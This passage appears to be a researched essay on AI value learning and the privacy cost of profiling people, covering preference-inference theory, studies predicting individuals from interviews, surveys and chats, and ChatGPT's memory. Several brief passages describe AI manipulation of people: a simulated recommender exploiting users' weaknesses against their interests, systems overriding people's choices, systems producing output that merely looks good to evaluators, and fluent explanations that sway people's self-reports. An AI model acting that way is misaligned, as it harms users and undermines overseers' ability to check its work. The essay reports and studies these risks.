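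A sensible explanation of Ruth's behavior also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how big they are. In one experiment the paper cites, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Ruth would need to include the size of such effects for each of her biases, which makes it longer than the silly explanations.

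Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this last claim, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The result about opposite values doesn't depend on it, though it does assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest program, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem either.

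### Adding assumptions

People guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Such assumptions seem too obvious to state, but a program doesn't have them unless someone supplies them.

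In the cake example, assuming β is positive is enough to show that Ruth prefers cake. Economists build this assumption into their models. The choice formula in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides values by the scale of the random noise in people's choices, and that scale can't be negative.

Stronger assumptions let an observer learn more from the same data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different film genres. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for her but not how much she values the others. If it assumes that her choices come to follow a formula like the one above, with a known β, it can use how often she picks each option to estimate the differences in how much she values them.

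These assumptions can work well in practice. The same survey of discrete choice describes a Google Maps project that fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The quality of the recommended routes improved by 16–24%. The engineers reasonably assumed that most drivers are trying to reach their destination by a route they like, but recording another 110 million trips would not have removed the need for that assumption.

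A company that logs 10,000 of Ruth's choices instead of 100 intrudes on her much more, but it still has to make the same assumption about how her choices relate to her values. This weakens one possible justification for surveillance, that collecting more data is enough to reveal what people value.

### Wrong models of people

The assumption that people mostly choose what they value is not always close enough to the truth. In a post on inverse reinforcement learning, the researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways it fails. An observer can be wrong about which actions were available to someone, what they knew, or what they were planning. If a woman walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. If a man keeps forgetting his password, the program might infer that he likes resetting it.

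They also compared two models of a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. The first model assumed she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of her relaxing, it gave a very high probability that finishing mattered less to her than avoiding the work. When she did finish, it treated the whole sequence as noisy, and its estimate returned to roughly its starting value. The second model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to immediate comfort, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care. The models produced different results from the same behaviour because they made different assumptions about human error.

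How accurately a model predicts someone's actions is weak evidence of whether it has their values right. Suppose a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse. The first model's mistake would become obvious if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that the person would ignore the shortcut.

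Even testing a model of someone's behaviour in every possible situation might not be enough to show what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed. The assumption that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, but most people who know about addiction would hesitate to conclude that an assistant should offer him cigarettes.

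### Short records and inferred values

More data helps with some of these problems. Companies often have short records of many people, but long-term plans only show up in a long record of one person. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to election polls. If a candidate gains 2 points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Similarly, a week of data from each of 10,000 households might not show whether someone who studies every evening enjoys it or has an exam in June.

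In his introduction to their post, Rohin Shah notes that short records would not be a problem for an observer who knew everything a person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to that observer. So a designer can have a good reason to want longer records, but the most useful ones would cover months of a single person's life, offline as well as online, and still wouldn't separate Bob's values from his addiction.

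De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values, which is a less intrusive way to deal with limited observation. If the assistant knows that Ruth hates mould and that she believes damp air causes it, it can predict that she would value a dehumidifier without watching her shop for one. This also works for events that have never happened, such as new kinds of catastrophe, where statistics about past behaviour don't help.

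However, the method needs some correct values to start from, and it assumes that people pursue their goals fairly rationally. In the earlier example, heating the bathroom was worth 10 to Ruth because she valued mould at −50. If she valued mould at +50, the same calculation would make heating worth −10, but she would still turn on the heating if she acted against her values. Value-to-value inference can spread a wrong starting value to many new cases as easily as a correct one.

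### Asking people

The assistant could ask Ruth whether she prefers cake. Her answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, and the assistant has to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind. But that assumption is often more plausible than the assumption that her actions reflect her values, especially when she says she wishes she ate less cake. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simpler setting, where direct and reliable declarations can remove the ambiguity that remains however many passive records are added.

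People's answers aren't perfectly reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. Steinhardt and Evans mention giving more weight to choices that people make after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period, but they say that turning this into a safe and practical algorithm is still difficult.

A deeper objection is that people may have no fixed preferences to discover. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences from memories, social context and identity, and that preferences are not hidden causes of behaviour. If this is right, Δ may not have a definite value until Ruth faces a choice, and how the assistant words its question may affect her answer. The main argument for the theory is that it needs fewer assumptions than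 rival theories, which isn't decisive, but the theory fits the effects of question order well.

Asking is also better for consent. A conversation can reveal sensitive things, but Ruth knows when the assistant asks her something and can refuse to answer. She has no such opportunity when it infers her tastes from what is in her bin.

### The danger of knowing people's mistakes

If the assistant corrects for Ruth's mistakes instead, it needs a good model of them. Gorman and Armstrong argue that knowing her mistakes is more dangerous than knowing her values, because a system can exploit a weakness without giving her anything she wants.

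They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender, which picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. The probability that the user does so is

e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the tricks that work on that user. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with 0 for doing something else, so only the preferences count.

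Suppose a user finishes an enjoyable video (Δ_R² = 0.05, Δ_p² = 0.5) 58% of the time and gains 5. The same user finishes a manipulative video (Δ_R² = 0.2, Δ_p² = 0.05) 78% of the time but loses 10. The recommender picks the manipulative video because the user finishes it more often.

Averaged over 150 simulated users, a recommender given both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with a net loss of about 2.4. When a recommender always chose the video the user would most enjoy, users finished about 46% and had a net gain of about 3. Two recommenders that each started with only one kind of information were equally good at getting views, but the one given only weaknesses did more harm at first. Over time, both learned the missing information from viewing histories and became similar. The model assumes that tricks have no value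 to users, so it can't show how harmful real recommenders are. It does show why hiding someone's weaknesses from a system may protect them only temporarily if the system can keep observing their behavior.

A system designed to help people could also misuse this knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a system has learned what someone wants and detects that they are pursuing it badly, it can score higher by overriding their choices. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination.

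### Doing without models of people

Perhaps designers should try to avoid modeling people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that AI safety researchers should put more work into advanced systems that don't model human preferences or thinking. Their reasons concern safety, but such systems would also need much less personal data.

One reason is that models of people make a system harder to check. Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design public transport for a new city, test it on imaginary cities, and find that the plans look good. This is fairly strong evidence that the plans are good if the system knows nothing about people's judgement, but weaker evidence if it has learned what people approve of, because it may have produced plans that merely look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes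 high marks weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

Models of people could also make software bugs more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a puzzle-solving system's goal, the system will probably be bad at puzzles. The same error in a system that maximizes human preferences would make it pursue what people hate. An accurate model of people would also help a faulty system manipulate them, and outsiders could coerce a system designed to promote human values by threatening what people value. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

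Avoiding these models would rule out some designs and make others less useful. Hibbard's design would be impossible, since its goal consists of ratings by modelled people. Ruth's assistant could hold a room at 20°C, but it would struggle to "make the bedroom ready for sleep". Someone would have to translate each vague request into a precise task, and precise specifications often leave out things people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that it isn't obvious how, say, a system that only proves theorems would lead to a good future. Even a transport plan contains information about the people who will use it, and modelling people may be the best way to do many jobs.

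They don't consider their arguments decisive. They recommend deciding early whether a system will model people, because a designer should either do it very well or, if it seems too dangerous, not do it at all. The choice also affects training, because they expect a system trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Today's chatbots learn from huge amounts of human text, so they already know a great deal about people in general. If a company gave such a chatbot no record of Ruth, that would protect much of her privacy, but the chatbot could still use its general knowledge of people to manipulate her.

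## How well interviews, questionnaires and chats predict a person

A chatbot can predict many of Ruth's opinions from just her age, sex, race and politics. Since 2024, several research teams have measured how much such predictions improve when people give the model more information about themselves. These studies test prediction, and a model can predict someone well while being wrong about what they value. But a model that can't predict Ruth's answers to questions about her values probably hasn't learned them, so the results give a rough idea of how intrusive value learning needs to be.

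### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults from two-hour voice interviews. An AI interviewer asked each person for their life story, then worked through the rest of a script that sociologists had written for another project, adding about 80 follow-up questions of its own. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. To simulate someone, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

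The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's backgrounds and attitudes. They took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

The repeat matters because people don't always give the same answer twice, and it would be unfair to expect a model to match Ruth's answers more often than she does. Park and colleagues therefore report

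normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matched / share the person repeated two weeks later

The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' survey answers (about 122 of 177), and the participants repeated 81.25% of their own (about 144). The study's well-known figure of 85% is the first percentage divided by the second, not the share of answers the model got right. Random guessing would match 27% of the answers.

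A simulation given only someone's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or about 102 correct answers. Two hours of interview therefore added roughly 20 correct answers out of 177. Demographics can't predict much better than this, because many people share them. A model given only demographics can't distinguish between the two 67-year-old white women described in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), one of whom eats 800 kcal a day and the other 2,200.

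How much the interview helped depended on what the model had to predict. On personality, simulations based on demographics had a normalised correlation of 0.55 with people's real scores, and those based on the interview reached 0.80. But simulations based only on a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves reached 0.75. In the economic games, where people decided how much money to give to others or risk on them, the interview made no detectable difference to the size of the model's errors. This is a concern for value learning because the games were the part of the study where people's choices could cost them money.

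Interviews made the simulations fairer. The gap in survey accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted political groups was 12.35 percentage points with demographics alone and 7.85 with interviews. A system that guesses to protect people's privacy is worst for those whose views don't fit their group's stereotype, because they have the most to gain from telling the model more.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the gap of roughly 15 points between interviews and demographics the best existing estimate of what an interview adds to a stereotype. It also notes that the test was narrow, because Park and colleagues compared recorded answers and didn't check whether a simulation could pass for the person in conversation, let alone to someone who knows them well.

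### Shorter interviews and surveys

A model given far less of an interview keeps much of its advantage over one given only demographics. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the equivalent of 96 minutes of talk, the normalised score fell only from 0.85 to 0.79, still about 8 points above the score for demographics. Reducing the transcript to bullet points gave 0.83, so the model seems to have relied more on facts about people than on how they talk. However, the randomly cut transcripts still included material from the whole conversation. A real 24-minute interview would have to skip topics or rush through them, and it might do worse.

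In a 2026 revision of the paper, which has a new title, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and gave it different amounts of data:

| What the model knew about each person | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
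| *The person's own answers, two weeks apart* | *79.5%* |

The survey answers were as useful as the interview, although the surveys took a median of only 55 minutes and did not ask people to tell a machine their life story. Using both added just 3.4 points over using one, which suggests that they mostly give the model the same information.

In 2024, Park and colleagues concluded that interviews were better. Simulations built from interviews scored 0.85, while those built from survey answers and games scored 0.76. But the 2024 test made prediction from surveys harder than the 2026 test did, because it hid every answer in the same category as the question being predicted. The 2026 test hid only the questions being predicted, so the simulation could use a person's answer to one question about religion to predict their answer to another. A survey can therefore probably replace an interview when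 its questions are close to the ones that matter, but it's less clear that it can otherwise.

### What the participants agreed to

Park and colleagues spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that the data would go into AI models which "aim to simulate how [they] might behave in specific situations". They also warned that complete anonymity was hard to achieve even with names replaced, and that the models might later become more powerful and infer more. Participants received $60 for the first round and $30 for the second.

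Participants can withdraw at any time, and the researchers promise to do their best to honour data removal requests for 25 years. This is easier than it would be for most AI systems because the simulation of a person is just their transcript in a prompt, so deleting the transcript deletes the simulation. Withdrawal would be harder for two comparison models in the 2026 revision, because the researchers trained them on participants' answers.

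In 2024, the researchers planned to give outsiders open access to aggregated answers to fixed questions. Anyone who wanted to ask individual simulations new questions would have to pass a review, accept audits and agree to non-commercial use. According to the revision, academics can now apply for people's de-identified survey answers and each simulation's answers to the same questions. The researchers haven't publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and say nobody will use them commercially.

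These terms protect the data unusually carefully, but they don't cover the method. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They disclose this, and say that they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Simile can't use the interviews, but it can use what the researchers learned from them about simulating people, and participants have no say in that. The interviewer also asked about childhood, family and relationships, so the transcripts must describe many people who never saw a consent form.

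Restricted access is also a scientific problem, because outsiders can't check how much the interviews had in common with the survey questions. Critics complained about this. For the 2026 revision, the researchers tried to address the complaint by screening all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and removing 27 survey questions that were too similar. That should reassure readers somewhat, but they still can't check the transcripts themselves.

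### Digital twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the critics Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", a popular name for language models set up to imitate particular people. The twins were based on a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences, taking nearly two and a half hours on average. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain news article or apply for a certain job, and asked the twins the same questions.

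They scored each of the twin's answers by how close it was to the person's own. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. On average, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 when given nothing about the person. On a seven-point scale, the average miss was about 1.60 points with no information, 1.52 with demographics alone, and 1.51 with more than 500 of the person's answers.

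The twins did slightly better when judged by correlation. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20 for full twins, 0.145 for twins with demographics and 0.08 for twins with no personal data. The detailed data helped distinguish people, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them.

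Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, partly because they calculated them differently. Park and colleagues took one person at a time and compared the model's answers with that person's answers across many questions. A model can do well on this measure by predicting the same answers for everyone. For example, if people rate a list of things that includes holidays and dental surgery, nearly everyone will prefer holidays, so the same sensible ratings will correlate strongly with each person's answers without showing who likes holidays most. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared people, which is a better test of whether a model's predictions reflect anything specific to an individual.

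This doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Park and colleagues' interviews also clearly beat demographics on plain accuracy. The interview format is also an unlikely explanation, since survey answers did equally well in their 2026 revision. The difference more likely comes from the questions. The General Social Survey asks about politics, race and religion, which people also discuss when they tell their life story. Peng and colleagues asked about hiring algorithms, luxury goods and other topics far from what the twins had been told. Park and colleagues similarly say that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth adding for a task about exercise.

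If that's right, compiling a large general file on someone is a poor use of effort. Five hundred answers on the wrong subjects gave the model almost no useful information, while a shorter survey on the right subjects gave it quite a lot. This would also favor specific consent, because data that fits the stated purpose would also be the data that helps the model predict.

### Value-laden decisions

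The same problem appears with moral questions. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had an AI system interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The interview covered ten psychological areas, with three to five follow-up questions. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas in everyday settings, where the options traded one value or obligation against another.

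GPT-5 matched 40.0% of participants' answers when it had the full transcript and 39.2% when it knew nothing about the person. Always giving the most common answer among the other participants did slightly better, at 40.7%. With only 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit from the transcript, but the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

Su and colleagues then had a second AI system read the transcripts and classify the causes of GPT-5's mistakes. For 85% of the mistakes, it found nothing in the transcript that would have distinguished the person's choice from the other options. So GPT-5 usually failed because the transcript lacked the evidence it needed. The interviews did reveal personality, raising GPT-5's success rate at identifying people's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 types in a popular personality scheme, from 33% to 54%. But knowing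 that someone is conscientious and warm apparently isn't enough to predict whether they would report a friend who cheats.

This is a problem for Hibbard's design, in which the acting system asks a model of Ruth to rate futures that nobody has lived in. Those futures would be much further from her record than Su and colleagues' dilemmas were from the interviews. Hibbard could reply that his system would watch her for years rather than rely on an hour of typing. That reply has some support. Su and colleagues cite work in which models built from people's digital traces, or years of public comments, did better. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of everyday computer use, collected with consent, to improve predictions of what people do.

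Researchers can respond to weak predictions by collecting more data or by asking better questions. Su and colleagues favour questions designed around the decisions themselves. This is much less intrusive than collecting more data, but it only works for decisions that somebody anticipated. They also recommend that people not delegate value-laden decisions to a simulation of themselves, which seems sensible for a simulation that predicts no better than the majority answer.

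### A month of casual chat

People reveal a lot about themselves without answering questions about their values. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people to text a chatbot called Day over several weeks. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to talk like a good friend. The instructions didn't mention values. Participants talked about dinner plans, video games, exams and burnout. On average, they sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting, although the study required only 40 minutes.

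They also filled in a questionnaire developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each of its 57 items describes a person, such as someone who thinks it's important to care for nature, and participants rate how similar that person is to them on a scale from 1 to 6. Three items measure each of 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and personal security, which gives a value profile of 19 numbers.

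Next, an AI system answered five questions as if it were the participant. Two questions were the same for everyone, one on wealth and one on community versus individual freedom. The other three were ones the participant would ask a potential friend. For each question, participants saw four unlabelled answers. One was based on their chats, one on their questionnaire scores and one on random values, and one deliberately expressed the opposite of their views. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and the researchers converted the average to a percentage, with 1 as 0% and 6 as 100%.

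| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Questionnaire | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Opposite values | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

These percentages measure how much an answer sounded like the participant, not how often the AI system was right. Answers based on random values scored 51%, partly because they were pleasant and vague enough to suit almost anybody, so it makes more sense to measure gains from 51% than from zero. The chats added 26 points and the questionnaire added 22, so the questionnaire's 19 numbers captured about 85% of the gain from weeks of conversation.

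### Whether the extra intrusion was worth it

Taken at face value, this suggests that a system can learn a person's values with much less intrusion than reading their chats. A questionnaire takes minutes, Ruth can work out roughly what her answers reveal, and it can't accidentally pick up her son's drinking or her mother's politics. If the questionnaire gives an assistant most of what it needs to know about her values, a designer who also wants to read her conversations should have to explain why the assistant needs the extra information.

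The comparison may even overstate the usefulness of the chats. Participants rated whether an answer was "like me", so their ratings reflect its style as well as its content. The chats included plenty of examples of how people write, while the questionnaire had none. Many participants commented on style, and some said that an answer expressed their beliefs in words they would never use. Part of the four-point gap may therefore come from imitating someone's texting habits, which an assistant doesn't need to do to respect their values.

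But 20 people are too few to settle the question. The gap of four percentage points is about 0.2 on the six-point scale, and individual ratings varied by around 1.2 points. Treating the 100 ratings of each kind of answer as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 percentage points in favour of the questionnaire to about 11 in favour of the chats. The observed gap could be due to chance, or the true gap could be large enough to matter. On the same rough assumptions, a study would need around 110 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of four points.

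The sample was also unusual. Yun and colleagues recruited through their own networks, and the participants were aged 20 to 29, with an average age of just under 23. Most were students or recent graduates, who might be more open with a chatbot than older people, or have less settled values. The five questions also cover very little of a person's life. The questionnaire did slightly better on the question about wealth, while the chats had their clearest advantages on the others. Answering a question a friend might ask, such as "what do you do for fun?", requires particulars that a score for hedonism doesn't include.

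### Predicted and self-reported values

Yun and colleagues also had an AI system fill in the 57-item questionnaire from the chats alone, and compared its answers with the participants' own. It matched their answers exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. The two sets of value scores correlated moderately, at about 0.58.

The chats clearly contained some information about people's values, but 63.6% is less impressive than it sounds. Someone guessing at random on a six-point scale would be exactly right about 17% of the time and, if people's answers were evenly spread, within one point 44% of the time. People tend to agree that good things are important, so someone who always guessed 5 could do considerably better than random guessing.

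Some of the errors came from treating silence about a value as evidence that it didn't matter to the person. One participant rated his country's security 5 out of 6 in importance, but the AI system gave it a 2 because he never talked about it. Another gave nature a 6 and got a 2, even though he had talked about meditation and thought the connection was obvious. A third got a low score for wanting wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Watching someone for longer would fix a few of these mistakes, but most people can go years without telling a friend that they value national security, and one direct question would be enough to find out.

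When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75% preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers. The other 25% preferred the AI system's version, some with good reason. One had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that the AI system's bolder answers suited her better. People also answer questionnaires as the person they would like to be. One participant thought his chats had revealed a wish to be rich that he wouldn't admit to on a form.

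It is hard to tell whether such a person has learned something or the AI system has talked him into it. The man whose score for national security was too low read the explanation and began to agree with it, saying he just didn't think about the subject. If the AI system can change Ruth's account of her values by explaining its guess fluently, her agreement is weak evidence that the guess was right. This is a problem for any plan to make profiles accurate by asking people to check them.

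### Who gets the profile

After the study, 17 of the 20 participants were worried about companies using this technique to create value profiles. Yet 70% said having an AI system analyse their conversations hadn't made them uneasy. This difference fits Nissenbaum's account of privacy, since a company would receive the information on quite different terms from the researchers. The participants had chosen to take part in the experiment, so other people may well be more worried.

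Participants also talked about other people in the chats. One discussed her mother's politics and another his roommate's habits. Yun and colleagues warn that a system can build up implicit profiles of these people. They argue that value learning from conversation should be visible, limited and revocable, and that users should be able to see what the system infers about others through them. But showing Ruth a profile of her son's values, for example, would intrude on him further.

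### Using less of a profile, and starting from shared preferences

A system may not need to use everything it knows. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, collected the same 57-item questionnaire from 959 Americans and tested ways of adapting a chatbot's advice to 152 of their profiles. For each request, a language model scores how relevant each of the 19 values is, and the system calculates

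s = u × r

where u is how much more (or less) the user cares about that value than about their other values, and r is its relevance, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The chatbot then sees only the two values with the highest s, plus up to two relevant ones that the user cares little about.

Suppose Ruth asks whether to take a better-paid job abroad. Security scores 0.8 for her and is fully relevant, so s is 0.8. Caring for family scores 1.4 but is only half relevant, so s is 0.7. Excitement scores −0.9 and is fully relevant, so s is −0.9. Tradition scores 1.2 but isn't relevant, so the chatbot is told only that Ruth values security and family and doesn't care much about excitement.

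This selective method matched users' priorities better than giving the chatbot demographics or the whole profile, and it reveals less at each request than the whole profile does. Ruth's device could keep the full profile and pass on two or three values at a time, although a company that kept every request could gradually piece the profile together. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether the advice expressed the user's priorities, but not whether it led people to choices they were happy with. Su and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that broad values decide such choices.

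Another way to reduce data collection is to learn what people have in common before a system interacts with the user. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for assistants that speak up without being asked. Language models played 1,000 invented people, each living a week of daily life with an assistant. From these simulations, a model learned five dimensions on which preferences differ: when to interrupt, which areas of life matter most, how much to do without asking, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to different settings.

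The assistant starts with this general knowledge and then adjusts to its owner using simple feedback on its actions. It does this on the device by shifting some of the numbers inside the model as it runs, without retraining the model or sending anything to a server. In simulations, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and reported more satisfaction and trust as it adapted over several sessions.

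The manufacturer could therefore build an assistant that learns to stop reminding Ruth twice, without first collecting logs from thousands of real households. Using invented people is a weakness, since Peng and colleagues found that language models portray people as too similar and too stereotyped. This does less harm here than in a digital twin, because the simulation only has to supply the right dimensions of preference, and Ruth's own reactions show where she falls on them. The assistant could still fail someone like Hibbard's C, with an unusual need that none of the 1,000 personas had. The preferences are also modest. Learning that someone wants to be asked before any purchase over $50 is far from learning how they would rate the future of humanity.

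## ChatGPT's memory and what companies do with chat records

OpenAI's ChatGPT saves notes about its users and uses them in later conversations. With hundreds of millions of users, it is by far the largest system that learns about people by talking to them. The notes record a lot about what people want, although nobody designed them as a value profile. OpenAI now uses them for more than answering questions.

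### How the memory works

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. In the original version, now called saved memories, the language model can call a tool named "bio" during a conversation to store a short note, such as "User is learning Python". The model does this when the user asks it to, or when it predicts that something the user mentioned will be useful later. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish. When she later asks for a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

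A language model doesn't carry anything over from one chat to the next by itself. It works with the text it receives, called its context, so ChatGPT adds the stored notes to the context of a new chat along with the user's question. Saving a note doesn't retrain the model, and deleting the note stops ChatGPT from using it in later chats.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that automatically summarizes a user's past chats. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, explains that the system inserts this summary into every new chat. Willison, a programmer, got ChatGPT to print what appeared to be his own summary. It covered his programming interests, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, listed his home as Half Moon Bay, California, and rated 25% of his recent messages as "good interaction quality". When he asked for a picture of his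 dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a "Half Moon Bay" sign he hadn't asked for. He also had to repeat an experiment on whether ChatGPT could guess where a photo was taken, because it already had his location.

In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that relies on the background process and keeps revising a broad summary of each user. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary page, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the page may leave out details that the system can still use. The newer system holds more information about users than saved memories did, but shows them less of it. Willison points out that with saved memories, he could read every note and delete the ones he didn't like.

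### The case for remembering

OpenAI argues for memory by saying that people shouldn't have to explain themselves again in every chat. *Dreaming*, its announcement of the 2026 system, gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for an underwater flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it recommends a particular trigger that fits the diver's camera and housing.

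Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, accuracy at recalling facts about the user rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 system, and accuracy at following the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These tests measure how well ChatGPT uses what it has stored, so they can't show whether a system that stored much less would have been nearly as useful.

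The most sensitive facts ChatGPT remembers about a person are sometimes the useful ones. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports on a woman who needed vaccinations for a trip. A nurse suggested four, and ChatGPT suggested a fifth based on lab results the woman had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed that it was a good idea.

### What the notes contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied saved memories in the records of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The participants requested their ChatGPT records and donated them to the researchers. Each participant had at least 100 conversations, and 65 of the 80 had saved memories, 2,050 in total.

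To find out which entries users had asked for, the researchers searched the user's message before each one for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT seems to have written the other 96% without being asked. The search probably missed some requests, since 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in languages other than English and the phrases listed in the paper are all English. But even if it missed four out of every five requests, ChatGPT would still have written about 80% of the entries unasked. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* is therefore misleading, because it describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember.

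The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every entry using definitions from the GDPR. It labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data, such as names and jobs, and 7% as containing the sensitive data that the law protects more strictly, which includes health, religion, ethnicity and political opinions. Health was the most common of these, and 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories.

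These percentages are uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but GPT-4o agreed with them only 74% of the time on average. That much disagreement matters most for rare categories. If GPT-4o caught every sensitive entry but also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, only about 2% of the entries would really be sensitive. If it missed sensitive entries instead, the true share would be above 7%. ChatGPT clearly did save some health details, though. One entry, in Italian, records that the user has rheumatoid arthritis.

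GPT-4o was much more reliable at finding psychological information, agreeing with the researchers 93% of the time. It found some in 52% of entries, including one recording that the user has been lonely at times despite having friends and family. But 73% of these entries were about desires, and the researchers count any preference, wish or goal as a desire. A note that someone likes short answers would qualify, so the 52% is less alarming than it sounds.

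This is the more important number for value learning. Dash and colleagues point out that the entries contain far more about lasting goals and plans than about passing moods. A list of someone's goals, plans and beliefs is close to what a designer would want in a value profile, and ChatGPT compiled such lists from conversations about other things.

### Stated and inferred facts

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of ChatGPT's memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. This figure is hard to interpret because they define it by how many of the words in a memory also occur in the user's history, and they included earlier memories in that history. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the figure was 47%.

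In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

So between a seventh and a quarter of the entries were inferred data. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". This guess is harmless and probably right. But if Ruth asked about the side effects of an antidepressant for a friend, the same kind of guess would put a false medical claim in her profile, and the model would use it in later chats as if she had said it.

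### OpenAI's promise about sensitive facts

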